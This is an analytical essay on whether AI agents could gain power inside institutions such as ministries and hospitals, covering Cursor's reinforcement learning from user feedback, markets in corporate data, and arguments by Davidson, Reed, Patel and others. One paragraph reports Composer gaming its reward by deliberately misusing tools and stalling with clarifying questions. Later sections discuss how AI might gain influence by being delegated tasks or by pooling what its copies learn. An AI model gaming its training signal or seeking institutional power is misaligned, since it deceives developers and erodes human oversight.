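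Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40 percent chance this is +0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10 percent it is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. Cursor's real formula also accounts for things like the suggestion's size.

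The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, not an earlier one. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and gathers their responses, which takes an hour and a half to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 25 to 33 million requests for each version.

In September 2025, Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The number of useful suggestions would barely change, but the number of unwanted ones would fall from 70 to about 49.

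Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that does longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens of user interactions. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 percent.

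Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making such errors deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed and fixed both problems. A ministry's agent trained on its superiors' approval might likewise learn to avoid any decision that someone could object to, and that would be harder to notice.

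### Why each customer is harder

Tab can learn from everyone at once because accepting a suggestion means much the same thing for every user. Patel says no released model yet learns different things for different users in this way, though a few start-ups now retrain models for individual customers. Cursor says only that it is "exploring" ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations.

The main difficulty is that a single hospital produces too few examples. Suppose that retraining an agent raises a committee's approval rate from 70 to 72 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need about 8,000 requests under each version to detect that improvement reliably. At 50 requests a year, this would take 160 years per version. Two thousand hospitals, each with 50 requests a year, would together produce 8,000 in about a month.

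Large effects are much easier to see. The hospital's log of 50 requests was enough to suggest asking the workshop first. An institution can therefore teach an agent its most important customs with very few examples, but not the many small adjustments that Cursor gets from its users. The important customs are also the easiest to write in a note.

### What agents elsewhere can teach

Experience from other institutions is useful only where they work alike. These invented examples show the difference.

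| Institution | What agents elsewhere could learn | What only this institution could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | New spending usually needs the finance ministry's agreement before a minister will announce it | This minister follows one adviser on anything to do with money |
| Law firm | Partners check for conflicts of interest before they accept a client | One senior partner expects a phone call before anyone starts the check |
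| Hospital | Equipment requests often stall because nobody has planned the maintenance | The committee's chair asks whether the head of the workshop is happy |

General knowledge can make local knowledge quicker to find. Imagine a hospital with 20 departments, one of which can informally block a purchase. An agent that asked them in random order would need 10.5 attempts on average to find the right one. Suppose data from other hospitals show that it is the equipment workshop in 50 percent of cases, the IT department in 20 percent, infection control in 15 percent and building services in 10 percent, with the other 16 departments sharing the remaining 5 percent. An agent that asked in that order would need 2.4 attempts on average. It would still have to ask, because data about other hospitals can't establish which department can block a purchase in this one.

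General knowledge can also mislead. Boston's courts took almost three times as long as New Orleans's to handle a typical tort case, so an agent that expected the average time would have been wrong about both.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

People could also record their own work for AI to learn from. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) estimates how long this would take if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would produce 4,000 months of recordings per job, or 333 years, which Davidson rounds to 300. At 167 working hours a month, this is about 668,000 hours.

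Davidson's estimate of what AI could do with the recordings assumes that AI has already invented learning methods about as sample-efficient as people, or better. Davidson accepts that today's methods would need far more data.

The 300 years are also spread thinly. If 1,000 purchasing managers at 1,000 hospitals took part, the recordings would include about 4,000 committee meetings but only four at any one hospital. If everyone recorded from February to May, they would contain no November budget round. Davidson acknowledges part of this problem, saying that skills highly specific to one role would take longer because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does.

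Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, thinks that collecting the data would be only the start. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Reed suspects that developers would need months of such data to begin, that the first round would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed doesn't say how long a round would last, but if recording took four months and training and testing another four, three rounds would take two years.

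Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that this work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop". Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods to use directly. McIntyre's company has a commercial interest in this point because it sells an alternative to raw recordings, but the point also fits Cursor's experience. Cursor had a simple signal and millions of responses, yet it still had to correct its reward after seeing what Composer did with it.

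Davidson and Reed disagree mostly about how good the learner will be, which present evidence can't settle. But each round of learning must last at least as long as it takes to see results. Programmers respond to Tab within seconds, so Cursor can complete a round in two hours. A purchasing committee responds within a month, and a court may take more than a year. Running more copies gives the developer more examples in each round but doesn't make the committee meet sooner. Davidson's estimate is therefore more plausible for processing invoices than for getting a budget through a ministry.

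The total amount of experience is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ten thousand agents working for a month would accumulate 833 years of experience, more than Davidson's recordings contain. The AI company would still need permission to train on that experience.

### What AI companies may train on

AI companies mostly exclude business customers' data from training by default. The table combines the terms described in *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026) with Meta's terms, as described by the investor Tunguz. An API is a connection that lets a customer's own software use a model.

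| Company | May train on | Doesn't train on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individual users' ChatGPT content | Business customers' data, by default |
| Anthropic | Consumer chats, when the user has the setting on | Business and API use |
| Google's developer API, outside Europe | Free use | Paid use |
| Meta's Muse Spark API | Use at the "contributor" price | Use at the standard price |

These terms restrict training on data from the deployments where agents would learn most about institutions. A company that uses agents for purchasing would normally do so under business terms, so the agents' sessions wouldn't improve the shared model unless the company agreed.

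Meta charges customers less if they let it use their data. According to Willison (2026), the standard price in August was $1.25 per million tokens that the model reads and $4.25 per million that it writes. With the discount, customers pay $0.10 and $0.20. Tunguz treats the difference as the value of the data. For an agent that reads 30 tokens for every one it writes, the average price falls from $1.35 to $0.10 per million. On the 5 million tokens that an agent might read and write in six months, a customer would save only about $6. Agents often reread the same material, so the real saving could be many times larger. Meta may also be cutting its price to win developers from rivals, in which case the discount overstates what the data are worth.

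Some workplace material gets into training without the employer's agreement. Wall describes an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a personal ChatGPT account because the approved assistant has reached its limit. Under OpenAI's terms, users promise that they have the right to share what they enter, but here neither the employer nor the client has agreed. Wall says that nearly half of the people who use AI at work do so through personal accounts, though the post appears on the blog of a company that sells a competing assistant and so has a reason to stress the danger. A model can learn little about an institution from a pasted contract, since the chat seldom shows what the company did next or whether it worked.

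### The market in workplace records

AI companies are also buying experience. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. Demand for companies' internal records appeared suddenly in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

The largest documented sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google won a bankruptcy auction for about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, along with project documents, audits and financial databases. Google paid $10 million, or less than two cents a message. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, had bid $7.5 million. A Google spokesperson said the data could help improve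 the company's products and AI models.

The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 federal lawmakers criticized the deal. Google then agreed to exclude medical records, drug tests and disciplinary files, and to have an independent assessor check that the remaining data didn't identify anyone. A judge approved the sale on November 17, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

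Most sales are much smaller. SimpleClosure, which helps failed start-ups shut down, has handled more than 150 deals since it began selling their data in April 2026. One founder got about $25,000 for his company's code and expected about $15,000 more for its chats and documents. Brokers have also begun to approach companies that are still operating. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, chats, tickets and documents. The brokers told companies that AI labs had spent more than $45 billion on private data, a figure that would help them make a sale. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year.

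The market is growing quickly. Protege, which helps companies work out whether they can sell their data, has handled at least $100 million of deals this year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the report's example of what buyers want, a ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution and the code history shows the repair. Together these records show how to fix a fault, in a form that no public website would contain.

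Surge AI, another data company, uses such records to build simulated workplaces where agents practice. But nobody has published a test of whether training on real records works better than the alternatives.

Google can't use the institution-specific knowledge in Spirit's emails at Spirit, because the airline no longer operates. It has bought examples of how people at an airline handle delays, disputes and budgets. Removing names from the messages makes it harder to learn who had influence, though a model could still follow each person if the same code replaced their name throughout. Failed companies' emails may also be poor training data, since some of the habits they record may have helped the companies fail. Ministries and courts don't sell their emails in bankruptcy, so this market supplies little about the institutions that matter most to the argument about power.

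### Why companies refuse

Many companies have good reasons not to share their data. The main one, which Davidson describes, is that private data may give a company its advantage, and a model trained on that data could serve its competitors. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) compares today's situation to media companies' decision two decades ago to hand over their digital advertising space. Other companies can't share freely even if they want to. Law firms owe their clients confidentiality, and *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) points out that European law may prevent a defunct company from selling customer records that it never had the right to sell.

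Employees may object too. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would stop employers from selling workers' communications, even with the names removed. The bill would also restrict employers' use of these communications to train their own models, so it could limit learning within a company as well as pooling data between companies.

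Davidson suggests that AI companies could overcome refusals by paying enough. Suppose a company expects $50 million in future profits, and a model trained on its data would be worth $1 million to each of 200 other companies. An AI developer that captured all of that value could pay $60 million and still keep $140 million. Such a sale would allow full pooling, and each additional seller would improve the shared model at that kind of work. But similar companies' records overlap, so the tenth seller would add less than the first and could expect a lower price.

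Current prices are far below that level. Warmly, a start-up that was being acquired, turned down an offer of up to $300,000 from Mercor for its internal data. Davidson replies that the data will be worth much more once AI can do more with them. Even then, some chief executives would rather keep running their companies, and others might hold out for a larger share. A law firm would also still have a duty to its clients, however much it was offered.

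Davidson finds another kind of deal more convincing. The AI company would tune a model on one customer's data and let only that customer use it. The customer would keep its advantage, and the model could learn who makes decisions there, which the shared model can't learn from other institutions. But other institutions would learn nothing, and Davidson accepts that learning would be slower than if companies pooled their data. The tuned model would also again have only 50 purchasing requests a year to learn from, so it would need sample-efficient learning, which current methods lack. Some customers might not trust the AI company to keep their data separate.

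An AI company could combine the two kinds of deal by training a shared model on records that companies had sold, then tuning a private copy for each customer. A hospital's copy would already capture much of how hospitals usually buy equipment, and would have to learn only how that hospital differs.

Davidson expects competition to wear down the remaining resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard not to. Ministries and courts face much less of this pressure because they have no rivals that could take their work.

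## Does gaining power through institutions require learning on the job?

A ministry can let an AI system draft its budget even if it never sells its emails. Power through an institution means lasting influence over its budgets, staff, rules or decisions. The intruders who stopped Marks and Spencer's online sales had no such power, because they could damage the company but not direct it. An agent that got one scanner approved wouldn't have any either. An adviser whose recommendations a minister nearly always follows does have power, even without an official post. An AI could have power without ever seeking it, because the definition includes influence however it came about.

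The argument that current AI systems can't gain such power has four premises.

1. Power through an institution requires local knowledge of how that institution works.
2. The data that AI companies train their models on doesn't contain this knowledge.
3. An AI can get the knowledge only by practicing inside the institution.
4. Current AI systems can't learn that way.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent. The conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as staff refusing to cooperate with an AI.

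### Lee, Reed and Patel

No one writer defends all four premises in this form. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, comes closest to an argument about power. In the 2023 essay that applied Hayek's reasoning to AI, Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but doubts that any single system could use this ability to take over the world. Lee argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be applied to every task. Knowing a lot about French literature, for example, doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets, and thinks armed forces and defense contractors are unlikely to share their knowledge of how to make weapons with a rogue AI.

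*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) considers an AI that improves itself inside a data center, with little contact with the outside world. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that most tasks have no records an AI could practice on. Plenty has been written about politics and business, but learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. A model could learn to predict every word of a presidential biography without learning how to become president. Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet, because people reveal what they want only when somebody makes them an offer. Reed admits hoping this is all true and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

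On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel explains why practice is much easier to arrange in some fields than in others. To train a model to write software, a developer can have a thousand copies of the model attempt the same task on identical copies of the code, then reinforce whatever worked. Nobody can rerun the 1948 Senate election in Texas to find out which of Lyndon Johnson's decisions won it. Court cases and new businesses can't be rerun either, and their results can take months or years to arrive.

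Suppose a campaign tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Detecting that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 1,600 elections with the tactic and 1,600 without it. But Johnson didn't have thousands of elections to learn from either. He had run for the Senate once before, in 1941, and lost. So at least some people can learn politics from very few examples, and Patel argues that current training methods need far more.

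Reed and Patel both expect AI to acquire these skills once companies deploy it widely and it learns from the work, and neither concludes that AI can't gain power.

### Controlling an institution and running it well

The first premise has a long tradition behind it. According to *The Anthropology of the State*, a collection of writings on government, the sociologist Max Weber and others connected state power with specialized knowledge. To govern something, a state has to know about it, and trained experts have that knowledge.

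People can control an institution without being the experts on it, though. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, argue that a central AI planner would need a camera on every corner and a spy in every café to collect what people know. They consider tacit knowledge the best protection against such centralization, but they have an interest in its value because they plan to build AI models tuned to individuals' knowledge. They also concede in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, since many governments control territory they badly mismanage. DOGE's control of the Social Security Administration is a smaller example.

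So the first premise is much more plausible for running an institution well than for controlling it. But keeping control can depend on running the institution well, because a board can dismiss a chief executive whose ignorance loses the company money, and voters can remove a government. Someone who can't be removed needs less local knowledge to stay in charge.

Knowledge is also not always enough. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama describes an AI engineer who suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionized workers fear for their jobs, shop owners don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make money by reselling water. Fukuyama argues that an AI might understand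 these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

That goes too far, because some cities have overcome such opposition. A mayor can guarantee the workers' jobs, phase in the higher prices and dig up one district at a time. An AI could propose the same bargain, but it couldn't make the workers believe the guarantee, because their trust depends on the mayor's authority and reputation. So in the water case the AI lacks standing more than knowledge, and it could use the mayor's standing if the mayor agreed to help.

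### What an agent can find out once it is inside

The second premise is mostly true. Training data includes general accounts of how ministries work, but very little about which adviser a particular minister trusts this year. Reed adds that learning efficiently from data doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

An AI that has not been deployed, or an agent that has just started work, lacks knowledge specific to the institution. But once a ministry has installed an agent, the agent can read last year's budget bids and the replies to them, even though they were never in its training data.

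Finding this knowledge still takes time. The newsletter Wyclif's Dust suggests separating "cognitive AGI", an AI that reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", because even a very smart person takes a long time to learn a new job. That is a good reason not to expect a capable model to be a capable official straight away, but an agent has less to find out than the months new hires take would suggest.

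### Asking, paying and advising

The third premise is that an AI has to practice inside the institution. One reader of Lee's essay asked what would stop an AI from getting the people who hold the knowledge to help it. Lee replied on Understanding AI that an AI could ask them, but not much faster than a person could. The information is scattered in small pieces across an organization, and workers couldn't put some of it into words even if they wanted to. If a stranger started asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell its staff to stop answering.

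Lee's point about strangers is a good one. In the simulated companies of 200 employees, the agent that documented a data table contacted people about 36 times. If each question from an outsider had a 2 percent chance of being reported as odd, the chance of at least one report in 36 questions would be about 52 percent. An agent the company had installed to document its data could ask the same questions without anyone finding it strange.

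An AI could also pay for the knowledge. Another reader pointed out that an AI with money could hire people to act for it and run millions of copies of itself on different parts of a plan. Human outsiders already hire people this way, such as a fixer to get a permit or a former official to give advice. The adviser who got Fetters into the Japanese hospital supplied both knowledge and standing.

Lee thinks that an AI would struggle to recruit anyone, because people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Later results favor AI more than either forecast would suggest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg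 and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test, and an official who leaks a budget plan risks far more than a donor.

The simplest way for an AI to get around the third premise is to advise someone who already has the knowledge. An experienced official can combine the AI's analysis with what she knows about her colleagues, so the AI needs to understand only what she tells it.

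### Building the learner first

The fourth premise is only partly true, because agents that keep notes already improve with practice at unfamiliar games. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that the remaining gap between AI and people could close quickly. AI developers can first build a method that learns from little data and later apply it to ministries, so they don't have to teach a model about each ministry separately.

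Davidson's plan relies on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and makes many years of progress in about one. During that period, automated researchers would look for a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person. They would develop it on one set of computer tasks, test it on very different ones, such as an online game or an awkward government IT system, and revise it until it worked on those too. They would also test it on a few real-world tasks.

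A learning method developed this way may also work in a real office, since methods that aren't specialized to one field tend to work in others. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it to do string theory.

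Reed doubts that isolated researchers could find such a method. To compare two learning methods, they would need to try both on a varied set of real problems, which evolution had but a data center lacks. He compares the result to his own record at *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

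Reed's objection is stronger for institutions than for most other work. Computer tasks usually give quick results, and developers can repeat them as often as they like. A learning method could pass every such test and still fail in an institution where results come once a year and people change their behavior in response.

But AI companies have an option between a sealed data center and the whole economy. They have budgets, hiring committees and office politics of their own, so a developer could test whether an agent learns who really decides things there. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding and for some legal and communications work. However, one company is a small and unusual sample, and it holds budget meetings no more often than other companies do. Reed's objection is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress than Davidson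 does, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

Nobody knows how hard the first step is. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words or parts of words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models need less data to reach the same level, but according to one published formula, even an infinitely large model would cut the amount needed only about tenfold. If that is right, AI companies will need a new method rather than a bigger model. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find that method. He leaves open whether AI that learns so inefficiently could do that.

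### Authority that people hand over

An AI may not need to win power inside an institution if people give it power because it is useful. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, though the essay represents only its author's views. The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AI systems to choose trades. One firm has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

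Suppose the careful firm has six analysts who each spend ten minutes on a trade. In an eight-hour day, they can approve 288. Checking every trade is hard because there are so many, and any delay loses business to rivals. A ministry that makes 300 equipment decisions a year can check every one without losing its work to a rival. The example fits financial firms much better than ministries and courts. However, officials are often short of time, and a tired official may have the same reasons as the second firm to stop checking.

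In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human work and thinking. Ordinary people have some influence over governments and companies beyond their votes and purchases because these institutions depend on their work. That influence would weaken as the dependence did. In this account, AI does not have to learn secretly how a ministry works, because officials who want its help will tell it.

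Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly supervised AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. But they also warn against requiring a person to approve every decision, because that person tends to start approving decisions without properly checking them, or the company loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access.

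The other reply is that people will resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that would slow them down. Society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, unlike in most of the history of technology. People form movements, governments change course, and the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major conflict before it arrives. The paper doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. The employees who share less once they know an AI could learn from them are a small example of such resistance.

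### Three ways to win a budget decision

Suppose an AI system favors spending $40 million on scanners for regional hospitals, and the health ministry has to decide whether to include this in next year's budget. In this example, health ministry officials rank about 300 bids each autumn, the finance ministry has to agree to the total, and the health minister follows one adviser on financial matters. The system could influence the decision in three ways.

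An AI agent could gain power by working its way up. An agent that starts by checking the arithmetic in hospitals' bids would have to gain a say in the ministry's priorities. It would need to learn how the ministry words a successful bid, which objections the finance ministry raises every year, and that the minister's adviser has more influence than the committee. Colleagues could tell it some of this, but it would have to learn the rest during budget rounds, which happen once a year. It would also need promotions, and ministries have no process for promoting software.

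The ministry could instead delegate the task. Two officials have two weeks to rank the 300 bids, or 160 working hours, which is 32 minutes per bid. They ask the agent for a ranking and check it. They want it to be useful, so they tell the agent what the ministry is looking for and correct its mistakes. The agent never has to learn about the minister's adviser, because the officials deal with the adviser themselves.

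How much power this gives the agent depends on how many decisions it changes. Suppose the officials follow its recommendation on 285 of 300 bids, but would have reached the same answer on 240 of those without it. The agent has then changed 45 decisions, or 15 percent, although an observer who saw only the final list might think it had made 95 percent of them. Its influence lasts if the ministry repeats the arrangement every year and the officials who used to rank bids move to other jobs.

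The system could instead advise an official. A deputy minister with 20 years' experience already knows the adviser and the finance ministry's habits. The AI prepares her costings, suggests answers to likely objections and drafts the paper. It has to learn what she wants and how she prefers to work, which might take a few conversations. If she wanted the scanners anyway, the AI is only helping her use her own power. It gains influence if its advice changes what she asks for. The same model might also be advising her counterpart at the finance ministry, and then it could influence both sides of the negotiation without holding a post in either ministry.

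| Route | What the AI has to learn | From whom | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising as a worker | How bids succeed, who decides and when to speak | Colleagues, files and several budget rounds | Promotions and colleagues' trust |
| Being delegated the task | The ministry's criteria and the officials' corrections | The officials who assign the work | Officials who rarely overrule it |
| Advising an official | Her aims and how she likes to work | The official herself | Her trust |

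Only the first route requires years of practice inside the ministry, so the four-premise argument is a reasonable objection to that route but a weak one to the other two. Those routes work only while the officials keep listening. If the agent's ranking embarrassed the minister, officials who still knew how to do the work could go back to doing it themselves the following autumn.

### "Cannot", "not yet" and "not without being noticed"

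People who find the argument reassuring may have any of three claims in mind. One is Fukuyama's claim that an AI *cannot* overcome political opposition, however intelligent it is. The reassurance would be permanent if an AI could never do any of the things an institution requires. But people learn how institutions work, and the evidence doesn't show that only people can. The strongest case for "cannot" is that an AI can't give itself the authority to, for example, settle a budget, but someone else can give it that authority.

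The fourth premise supports only the conclusion "not yet", and estimates of how long that will last differ widely. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. But automating work isn't the same as gaining power. One reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter agreed that learning methods transfer well, but was still unsure what this would mean for "hard power" and "social influence".

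Lee's point about strangers' questions supports a third claim, that an AI couldn't learn how an institution works *without being noticed*. This could remain true even after AI can learn on the job, but it protects the institution only if someone who notices also objects and can act. When officials delegate a task to an AI, everyone involved knows about it and most approve.

MIRI's essay argues that reversing such a decision gets harder over time. A hospital that starts using AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200 can't simply return to its old methods, because people would see that as letting 100 patients die every week. Large shutdowns are harder still. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover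 instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

Both examples involve services that work well and that almost everyone wants, but a ministry's budget ranking would draw complaints every year from the hospitals that lost out. Those complaints would give the minister a reason to look at how the agent had ranked the hospitals.

### If agents learn to learn on the job

If an institution relies on its AI agents lacking institution-specific knowledge, that safeguard could disappear in every department at about the same time. Patel pointed out in a 2025 essay on why advanced AI wasn't imminent that if copies of an AI pooled what they learned, that AI could in effect learn every job in the economy. Patel called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could happen without any further improvement in the learning method.

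An official who spent one annual budget round in each of a government's 30 departments would need 30 years to see them all, while 30 copies of an agent could cover them all in one autumn. If the copies could pool what they learned, they would know what each department had asked for, what it would have settled for and which of its arguments the finance ministry believed, which is more than most officials have ever known about their own government.

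Better learning would also make people delegate more. The officials who rank equipment bids currently check the agent's work, partly because it makes mistakes that any experienced colleague would avoid. Once it stopped making them, the officials would have less reason to check, so the agent would gain authority as it gained knowledge. It would already have its login, its files and its role in the process.

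Reed thinks it would be "great news" if AI could become good at politics and business only through wide deployment, because a superintelligence couldn't then develop in secret and take people by surprise. But AI would then already be working inside ministries and companies by the time it became good at running them. MIRI's essay similarly argues that the first system powerful enough to be dangerous will probably already be running much of the economy, since people give the most work to the best system they have.

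Confidentiality rules could slow this down by stopping copies in different departments from pooling what they know, and so could the budget, which would still happen only once a year. In a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that AI companies would release early, limited versions of continual learning and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore doesn't expect the first company to make progress on it to get far ahead of the others. Early versions would give institutions some warning, and a ministry could use the time to decide which choices its agents may never make, while it still employs people who know how to make them.
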